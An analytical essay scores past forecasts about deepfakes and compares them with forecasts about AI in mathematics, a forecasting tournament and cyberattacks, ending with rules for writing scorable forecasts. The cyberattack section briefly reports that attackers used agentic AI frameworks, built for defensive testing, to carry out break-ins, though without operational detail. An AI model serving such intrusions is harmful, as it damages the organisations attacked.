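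| Group | Right | Too soon | Too late | Not borne out | Unscorable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All verdicts** | 29 | 9 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 85 |
| **Quantity forecast** | | | | | | |
| Realism | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Required inputs | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Detectability | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Elections and propaganda | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| Other harms and volume | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
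| **Type of forecaster** | | | | | | |
| Computer scientists | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 27 |
| Legal, social and policy researchers | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| Politicians, governments and police | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Companies and consultants | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Journalists, forecasting sites and others | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| **Horizon** | | | | | | |
| Dated | 13 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 54 |
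| Undated or vague | 16 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 31 |

Excluding the unscorable verdicts, 29 of 69 (42%) are "right". That percentage deserves little weight because the sample is small and not random. Old forecasts survive when a journalist, committee or rival quotes them, which favours striking claims. Hao Li, Tim Hwang, and the pair Chesney and Citron account for 25 of all 85 verdicts. Computer scientists appear less accurate than legal and policy researchers, but ten of their 27 verdicts are Li's, and as a group they gave dates far more often, which gave them more ways to be wrong.

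All 17 verdicts of "wrong" on impact (the last two quantities in the table) went to forecasts that expected too much from deepfakes. Of the 23 on capability, 10 went to forecasts that overestimated the fakes and 13 to forecasts that underestimated them or expected too much from the defences. Part of this difference comes from what people put on record, because a warning of harm can only be wrong by overestimating the harm, and a harm that nobody predicted gets no verdict.

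Eight habits recur among the forecasts that went wrong, though the record can't prove that they caused the errors. Each habit also did no harm in at least one case. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, similarly found that very few studies of other old forecasts allow confident conclusions about what made some forecasters more accurate.

### Demonstrations and sudden revisions

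People who treat a demonstration as a product tend to predict that a technology will arrive sooner than it does. Laboratories could animate a face from one photograph more than four years before a journalist could easily order a good video double. Fortune (2020) reported that the RepresentUs ads of autumn 2020, which featured fakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un, were hard to make. The agency cast actors with body types similar to the two dictators and filmed them for footage to train the software. Anyone who saw only the finished ads could have concluded that propagandists everywhere could now make convincing fakes of politicians.

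FakeApp, by contrast, arrived much sooner than expected. The underlying software already ran on people's own computers, so it mainly needed to become easier to use. A demonstration is a better guide to availability when the software only needs that kind of improvement.

Revising a forecast sharply in response to one product can also make it too early. Li cited the app Zao when he brought forward his date for perfect deepfakes. The revision increased his error from about three years to about five, if "perfect" means convincing and usable by anyone.

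Crowds do this too. Alexander describes a Metaculus question about when an AI system would pass a set of tests of general ability. The forecast fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, and then fell again in April 2022. If the last estimate was the best one, though, the sharp revision after GPT-3 was mostly correct and reversing it was the mistake.

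Forecasters who hardly revise their forecasts can do worse. Alexander reports that ChatGPT, released three months after the 2022 survey of AI researchers ended, met five of the survey's milestones. The researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years.

### From capability to impact

Many election forecasts inferred how voters would behave from what a deepfake could show. This habit leads people to overestimate impact because it assumes persuasion is easy. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects evidence that it isn't. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman averaged the results of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight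 months, with only small effects on turnout.

Ordinary ads are an imperfect comparison, because a fake confession would give voters what looks like news about a candidate. But partisanship limits the effect of scandals too. In experiments by Barari, Lucas and Munger, people were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

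The inference from capability to impact worked much better for fraud and sexual imagery, because neither harm depends on persuading thousands of strangers.

Forecasters who ignored cheaper substitutes also expected too many deepfakes in 2024, when cheapfakes were far more common. But the opposite assumption, that a cheap substitute makes a new tool pointless, proved wrong in 2026, when advertisers spent heavily on AI ads although they could still have used misleading edits. Slowing down a video can make an opponent seem drunk but can't make them appear to recite a script.

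Worst-case reasoning assumes the most damaging fake at the most damaging time. McKenzie (2023), in *Is That Real?*, reports a warning from political experts at the University of Virginia that operatives could turn an election by releasing deepfake ads at the last minute. Hetzner points to the narrow margins in 2020, when Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by 44,000 votes altogether. Losing all three would have produced a tie in the electoral college. But a deepfake would have had to overturn the result in all three states at once, and nobody knows in advance which states will be that close, so deciding an election this way is harder than the figure suggests.

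People overestimate the probability of vivid scenarios, but a vivid scenario can still correctly describe a kind of attack that later happens, as the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly in Ireland showed. A broadcaster that had rehearsed the scenario would have been better prepared to respond.

### How likely is a fake that changes an election?

One way to check the scenario is to multiply the chances of its five steps: making the fake, spreading it, convincing voters, outrunning the correction and changing enough votes. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance. At 50% per step, the chance is about 3%. Who Targets Me's *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?* makes the same argument without numbers, comparing a successful deepfake to a thread that must pass through the eyes of several needles set a foot apart.

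The 3% chance applies to a single election, and there are many elections. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, explain that if an event has probability *f* in each of *n* independent periods, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. In their example, a 1% annual risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. At 3.1% per election, the chance that a deepfake decides at least one election would be about 50% over 22 elections and 96% over 100. Chesney and Citron could therefore have been right to expect a tipped election "sooner or later" even if a warning about any particular election was probably wrong.

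The 2024 elections give a rough check on the 50% figures. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 35 uses of AI for political deception that year. Those fakes already existed, so only four steps remained. At 50% per step, each attempt would have a 6% chance of changing a result, and the chance that at least one of the 35 did so would be 90%. Nobody has documented such a case. At 30% per step, the chances fall to 0.8% for each attempt and about 25% for at least one of the 35, which fits the record better. However, the count probably missed some attempts, many of the fakes had no close race to affect, and nobody could have detected a very small effect.

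The step-by-step method failed in a well-known case. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of about 2%. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, points out that Trump had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (*Nate Silver*, Business Insider).

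The article concludes that people shouldn't reason this way at all, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He accepts that people can mislead themselves with the method, but thinks it is sound if they estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have happened.

That condition is hard to meet for deepfakes because the steps depend on each other. A fake good enough to convince most voters would probably also spread further and be harder to correct. Someone who estimates the later steps from how ordinary fakes perform will therefore underestimate the total.

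The reply about many elections can lead to the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding up many possible routes to an event can exaggerate its probability. A 3.1% chance per election gives a 96% chance of at least one success in 100 elections, but if the real chance per election is a tenth of that, the result is 27%. Neither calculation is much use without evidence about the individual steps.

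### Missing dates, borrowed figures and present flaws

Leaving out the date makes a forecaster look better, because an undated forecast can't be judged too early. Among the scorable verdicts, 16 of 27 for undated forecasts were "right", compared with 13 of 42 for dated ones. The omission hides how soon the forecaster expected the event, though it doesn't bias the forecast in either direction. Leaving out the date can also be honest. Chesney and Citron had good reasons to expect more realistic fakes and new kinds of fraud, and both came, but they had little basis for choosing a year.

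Figures usually come to sound more certain as people repeat them, because the qualifications get dropped. This happened to the forecast that 90% of online content would be synthetic and to the projection of 8 million shared deepfakes. A widely repeated figure can still be right. Anyone could test the usual estimate that a face swap needed hundreds or thousands of pictures by making a deepfake, and it was consistent with what a reporter found by trying it.

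Forecasters who judge future deepfakes by the flaws of current ones predict advances too late or point to limits that soon disappear. Forgers could fix the lack of blinking in early deepfakes, and the limits on data and training time that Hwang described lasted only about three years for video. After the 2024 American election, Who Targets Me, which tracks online political advertising, said AI had played a small role partly because the tools weren't reliable or mature enough for campaigns to use. That may have been true in 2024, but it was a poor basis for predicting AI's role in the next election.

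Current flaws in deepfakes are good evidence for short-term forecasts, because a campaign has to work with roughly the tools that exist when it begins. Nisos based its correct forecast for the 2020 election on a search of the market at the time.

### How forecasters do on other subjects

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes about 280 experts who made some 28,000 predictions, while WNYC's *The Guessing Game* gives the total as more than 82,000. The two figures are probably compatible, because the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*), and a third of 82,000 is about 27,000.

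On average, the experts Tetlock studied did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Their style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. The experts he called "foxes" drew on many sources and qualified their views. They made better forecasts than the "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything and often called events certain or impossible.

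Tetlock and colleagues reject the common reading of this study as proof that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They report forecasts, some looking up to 25 years ahead, from 13 people asked in 1988 and 34 asked in 1997. Both groups forecast which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others (lower is better). Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

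Forecasters as a whole overestimated the risk of proliferation, but specialists did so less than everyone else. The researchers had also expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers in their own field, since this makes the field seem more important. People have the same suspicion about deepfake researchers. The samples are tiny, and the finding isn't directly about people who build deepfake detectors, but it is a reason not to dismiss a warning merely because the speaker has an interest in the subject.

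Studies disagree about how accurate technology forecasts are, mainly because they measure accuracy differently. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Chesney and Citron's capability forecasts fit this finding, since they were right about the direction and gave no dates. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, similar to the near-even split among forecasts of deepfake capability.

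*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports success rates of 38–39% for forecasts with horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. This rule is more lenient toward long forecasts than a plain deadline, because the margin grows with the horizon. In 2016, AI researchers predicted that software would match a voice actor in nine years, which would give that forecast a margin of about 2.7 years. If ordinary listeners are the judges, it missed by seven months and would count as a success. The forecast for the new-angle video would still fail, because it was more than six years too late and its margin was about three and a half years.

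Kott and Perconti got a much more favourable result. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensing and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had found a similar gap. A panel judged fewer than half of 100 forecasts from 1967 to be good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct.

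These scores aren't comparable with the 42% for deepfakes. Kott and Perconti removed vague forecasts and gave partial credit. They also accepted any technology that existed "in 2020 or earlier", so they didn't mark forecasts down for being too late. If the seven "too late" verdicts on deepfakes counted as successes, the rate would rise to 36 of 69, or 52%. Kott and Perconti also treated statements that a technology might be possible as forecasts that it would exist. Under that rule, Citron's remark that a deepfake "could" alter the 2020 election would be wrong instead of unscorable.

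Their method supports separating capability from impact. They asked only whether a technology was ready because they found this much easier to judge objectively than how widely people had adopted it or what effect it had. They acknowledge that they didn't count important technologies the forecasters had failed to predict, a weakness that applies equally to deepfakes.

### When is a warning good advice?

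A person can be right to warn of a disaster they think is unlikely. If a deepfake has a 3% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution would halve that chance, the precaution prevents $15 million of harm on average. It is worth paying up to that amount, even though there is a 97% chance that the disaster would not happen without the precaution. Such a warning should be judged as advice, by whether the precaution was worth its cost given what people knew at the time, rather than as a prediction that the disaster will happen.

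Forecasting specialists have long accepted that accuracy is not the only measure of a forecast. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says a forecast can succeed without being accurate. Vanston argues in *Better Forecasts* that a forecast's value depends on whether it improves decisions, and that some of the best forecasts never come true because people act on them. It is hard to defend any particular deepfake warning on that last ground, because the evidence that warnings prevented harm in 2020 is weak.

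This defence still requires a probability, because a warning that something "could" happen doesn't help anyone choose between a cheap precaution and an expensive one. If the chance in the example were 0.3%, the same precaution would be worth only $1.5 million. Gardner and Tetlock argue that it may be reasonable to spend a few hundred million dollars on tracking asteroids, but not a few trillion on defences in orbit, and that there is no limit to what people could spend on unlikely disasters.

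False alarms do harm too. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the published version of the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues, treats each forecast as advice to someone who will act if the probability is above a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more real dangers but produces more false alarms. The proliferation specialists did better at every threshold, so even decision-makers who differed in how cautious they wanted to be should have preferred their advice. Nobody can make this comparison for most deepfake warnings, because the speakers gave no probabilities.

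Warnings about deepfakes may lead people to doubt real pictures. In 2024, after months of warnings about AI-generated deception, a viral post claimed that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because her plane didn't reflect the people. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was angled away from the crowd, which thousands of people had seen. Partisans also dispute crowd sizes without mentioning AI, so the warnings may not have caused the claim, but they made it easier to believe.

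Some of the failed election warnings look better as advice than as forecasts. In 2019, Adam Schiff told social media companies to write policies on deepfakes before the next election. Writing a policy takes a large company little effort, so his advice was reasonable even if the chance of a serious attack was only a few percent. This defence doesn't work for the officials who said that Putin would use deepfakes to throw the 2020 election into chaos, because they made a prediction and it was wrong.

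## What carries over to forecasting other AI capabilities?

Forecasters mostly overestimated the effects of deepfakes, and they erred in both directions about what the technology could do. Either pattern could be peculiar to deepfakes. We can test this by looking at mathematics, where a proof is valid whether or not it persuades a large audience; a forecasting tournament, where participants gave probabilities; and cyberattacks, where people did misuse AI once it was good enough.

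### Mathematics

The 2016 survey that included the media milestones also had two mathematics milestones. The first required AI to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard annual contest for undergraduates in North America. Grace and colleagues report that the 45 researchers who considered it gave a median forecast of 33.8 years, or March 2050. The second required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and to think of the theorems itself. The 31 researchers who considered the second gave a median of 43.4 years, or late 2059.

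AI reached the Putnam standard about 24 years earlier than forecast. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The questions had been public for a year, but AI systems had also reached gold-medal standard on new questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July.

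The research milestone is harder to score. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

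Any top journal would want that theorem, but the proof doesn't meet the milestone as worded. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the work wasn't clearly autonomous, and a person had thought of the theorem 167 years earlier. The proof is also unreadable. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for people reached more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". On a strict reading the forecast isn't due until 2059, though it would be surprising if meeting the remaining requirements took another 33 years.

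One milestone from the 2023 survey is less open to dispute. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carried a $1 million prize. The forecast was 27 years, or late 2050. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, about the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, so this forecast, too, was about 24 years too late.

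The 2016 forecasts about media that can be scored missed by between seven months and seven years. The mathematics forecasts missed by more, partly because they looked further ahead (a nine-year forecast can't be 24 years too late). But they were also worse in proportion to the expected wait. The voice milestone, as judged by ordinary listeners, arrived after over 90% of the expected wait, and the new-angle video after a little under half. The Putnam milestone arrived after 28%, and the first Millennium Prize problem after about a tenth.

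One likely reason is that researchers judged tasks by how hard people find them. They expected AI to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by early 2022, about 28 years earlier than they expected it to match the best entrants in the Putnam math competition. In February 2023, Rethink Priorities judged that AI still couldn't fold laundry that well. The same habit caused smaller errors in the media forecasts, perhaps because early programs for generating pictures and speech already existed in 2016 and researchers could see how quickly they were improving.

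Another likely reason is that software can check a proof. A model can attempt a huge number of problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, without waiting for a person to check each one. No program can judge as reliably whether a video looks real to people, and a robot's attempts at folding a shirt are slow. This explanation benefits from hindsight, but proof-checking software existed in 2016, so researchers could have considered this advantage then.

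The researchers surveyed in 2023 already knew ChatGPT and GPT-4, but they still expected AI to take another 22 years, until 2045, to produce publishable theorems. That date was 14 years earlier than the one forecast in 2016, so they had revised in the right direction, but probably by too little. The difficulty of foreseeing today's language models in 2016 therefore doesn't fully explain the forecasting error.

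The medians also don't show how unsure the researchers were. Those who named years gave the research milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, by mid-2026, and a 90% chance only within 90 years. Anyone who planned around the median would have ignored a one-in-ten chance of a huge change within a decade. AI reached the Putnam milestone even before 2031, the date by which the researchers gave it a 10% chance.

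### A tournament with stated probabilities

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

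| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each result is scored as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But the same advances in language models raised all four results. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

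Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so the AI results don't show that experts underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from the specialists and $4.50 from the superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 600,000 and 320,000. People can copy a better program at almost no cost, but somebody has to pay for and build every carbon-capture plant. The specialists were closer than the superforecasters on AI and further off on climate technology, so they may have expected faster progress in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

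Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. For deepfakes, assuming no change would have been more accurate than most warnings about the 2020 election, but badly wrong about political advertising in 2026.

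People who did well on these short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks. So a good record on deepfakes would help little in deciding whose forecasts of an AI catastrophe to trust.

### Cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published dated forecasts about AI that use a fixed scale of probability words. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, forecast that AI would "almost certainly" (at least 95% on that scale) increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It predicted that novices would gain most, chiefly from more convincing phishing messages, and that sophisticated uses would still require expertise, money and good training data until 2025.

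In May 2025, the analysts put more weight on flaws in software. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on known flaws in systems whose owners hadn't installed the fixes. It rated fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 as "unlikely", which means a 25–35% chance.

Events in autumn 2026 closely fit the first of those two forecasts. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC described a marked rise in these attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic" frameworks, in which AI models carry out the steps of a break-in. Security staff originally developed them to test their own organisations' defences. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but the frameworks worked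 faster, searched more thoroughly and were cheap to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

The 2024 forecast is much harder to score. The rise the NCSC reported began eight months after the forecast's two years had ended, and its published totals don't separate attacks that used AI. The NCSC counted 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figure for the year to August 2026 as 80. If the NCSC counted them the same way each year, serious incidents more than doubled and then fell by 60% while AI kept improving. The NCSC is also the main source on whether its own forecasts came true, as the FBI was for part of its notice about deepfakes.

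The NCSC's analysts handled one point better than Tim Hwang, who gave no end date for the limits on tailored deepfakes. They expected the need for good data to limit attackers until 2025, and saw a "realistic possibility" that this limit would weaken as better models spread. By November 2026, the NCSC was attributing the low cost of attacks partly to cheap, capable open models.

Criminals have a much more direct reason to use AI than people who want to influence an election do. A ransomware gang can collect payment within days of locking a victim's files, while someone whose deepfake sways some voters may gain nothing, even if the candidate they favor wins.

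An attack also needs fewer things to go right. Suppose the attacker has to find a flaw, break in and get something valuable, with a 70% chance of success at each step. The attack then succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 17% for an election-changing deepfake, which needs five steps at the same odds. The number of attempts matters even more. A forger has to succeed before one election day, while an attacker who tries 5,000 targets and succeeds against only one in a thousand can expect five successes.

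Losses from cyberattacks are also easier to measure. Constantin reports that Jaguar Land Rover put the direct cost of a 2025 attack at about £196 million, and that government research puts the annual cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at £14.7 billion. Nobody has a comparable figure for deepfakes' effect on votes. But neither sum measures how much of the damage AI caused.

In 2024, cheap alternatives to AI helped keep political deepfakes rare. Attackers in 2026 also had cheap older tools that could do the same things, but they adopted AI because it saved time and labour. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a new tool reduces the time and labour each success takes, as well as whether it can do anything new.

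The table gives verdicts on the main forecasts from all three subjects.

| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: AI will match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | March 2050 | DeepSeek's model beat the top human score in November 2025 | Too late, by about 24 years |
| Researchers: AI will routinely and autonomously do publishable mathematics | 2016 | Late 2059 | The Riemann proof doesn't meet every condition | Not yet due |
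| Researchers: AI will solve long-standing mathematical problems | 2023 | Late 2050 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 | Too late, by about 24 years |
| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result | 2022 | July 2025 | AI reached gold-medal standard | Too late |
| Specialists: 8.6% chance of the same | 2022 | July 2025 | AI reached gold-medal standard | Too late |
| Both groups: machines will capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | 2022 | 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | Not borne out |
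| NCSC: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | January 2024 | January 2026 | No count of attacks that used AI | Unscorable |
| NCSC: AI tools will increase attacks on known flaws | May 2025 | 2027 | Marked rise from September 2026 | Right |
| NCSC: fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely | May 2025 | 2027 | The period hasn't ended | Not yet due |

### Will effects keep lagging behind capability?

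In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. The deepfake record mostly fits this view. A journalist could order a convincing video double about three years before political advertisers spent heavily on AI. Even the Riemann proof has so far given mathematicians little insight into why the hypothesis is true.

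Cyberattacks are a less reassuring example, because slow organisations make the harm worse when attackers change faster than they do. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, so the damage depends largely on how quickly organisations fix their systems. Attackers can adopt a new tool without waiting for institutional approval.

Other people think the pattern will break once AI automates AI research. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it works, automatically test much of the code it writes, and use the improvements to build the next model. None of this requires voters, hospitals or courts to change first. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, citing its rapid progress in mathematics as a major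 reason.

The mathematics forecasts somewhat support Patel's argument, since experts who expected slow progress were wrong by decades. But AI research is only partly like mathematics. Experiments take time and scarce computing power, and no program can check whether a research direction is promising the way Lean checks a proof. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

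Surveys don't settle the dispute. In 2016, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of first outperforming them at all tasks. Half thought the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. Their record on mathematics is a good reason not to rely on that 10% estimate. They also expected AI to outperform people at every task in 45 years but to be able to do every job only in 122 years, although Grace and colleagues had defined the two events in almost the same way. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, between 2047 and 2116.

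Deepfakes can't settle it either, because a better deepfake doesn't help anyone write better deepfake software. The two views are also partly compatible. Progress could speed up inside AI companies while its effects elsewhere still take years to appear. If the delay between a new capability and its widespread use kept shrinking, including in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, that would be evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' view.

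### How to write a better forecast

Six rules follow from these cases and from the deepfake record:

1. State the event, the threshold, the deadline and the source that will decide the outcome.
2. Give a probability. For a date, give the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, because the early date may matter most for planning.
3. Forecast capability and effect separately. For an effect, list the steps, who gains from it and how many attempts they can make.
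4. Work out what "no change" and the current trend would predict, and give a reason for departing from them.
5. Don't use human difficulty as a guide to what AI will find difficult. Ask whether software can check the answers and whether practice is cheap.
6. State any major assumption and how likely it is. The NCSC's 2024 forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", but gave no probability for one.

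Forecasts about cyberattacks show why wording matters. In November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely", meaning an 80–90% chance, that by 2028 a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. The summary of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reduced this to "likely", while its headline presented the attacks as certain. Even the original forecast is hard to score, because "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that a model helped to write or malware that a model controls during the attack, and the victim may never find out which kind was used.

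Another warning from the same week is easier to repair. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, saw a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". "Real prospect" is as vague as "could", "coming months" has no end, and the centre publishes several different counts. A scorable version would be:

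> Will the NCSC's annual review for 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2027 report more than 204 nationally significant incidents?

A threshold of 160 incidents, double the latest figure of 80, would be too low for "unprecedented", because there were 204 in the year to August 2025. "Unprecedented" could also refer to the size of the increase. The largest recent increase was 115, from 89 to 204, and adding that to 80 gives a threshold of 195, which is close to 204. If the centre changes its definition, the scorer should use a figure based on the old one, or cancel the question if there isn't one. The scorer should also cancel it if the review isn't out by the end of 2027.

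The past counts alone suggest a probability of perhaps 20%, since the figure would have to rise more than two and a half times in a year and has come close only once recently. The marked rise since September supports a higher estimate. A "yes" would show that Horne was right about the number of serious incidents, but the NCSC would have to start counting attacks that used AI before anyone could tell whether AI caused the increase.
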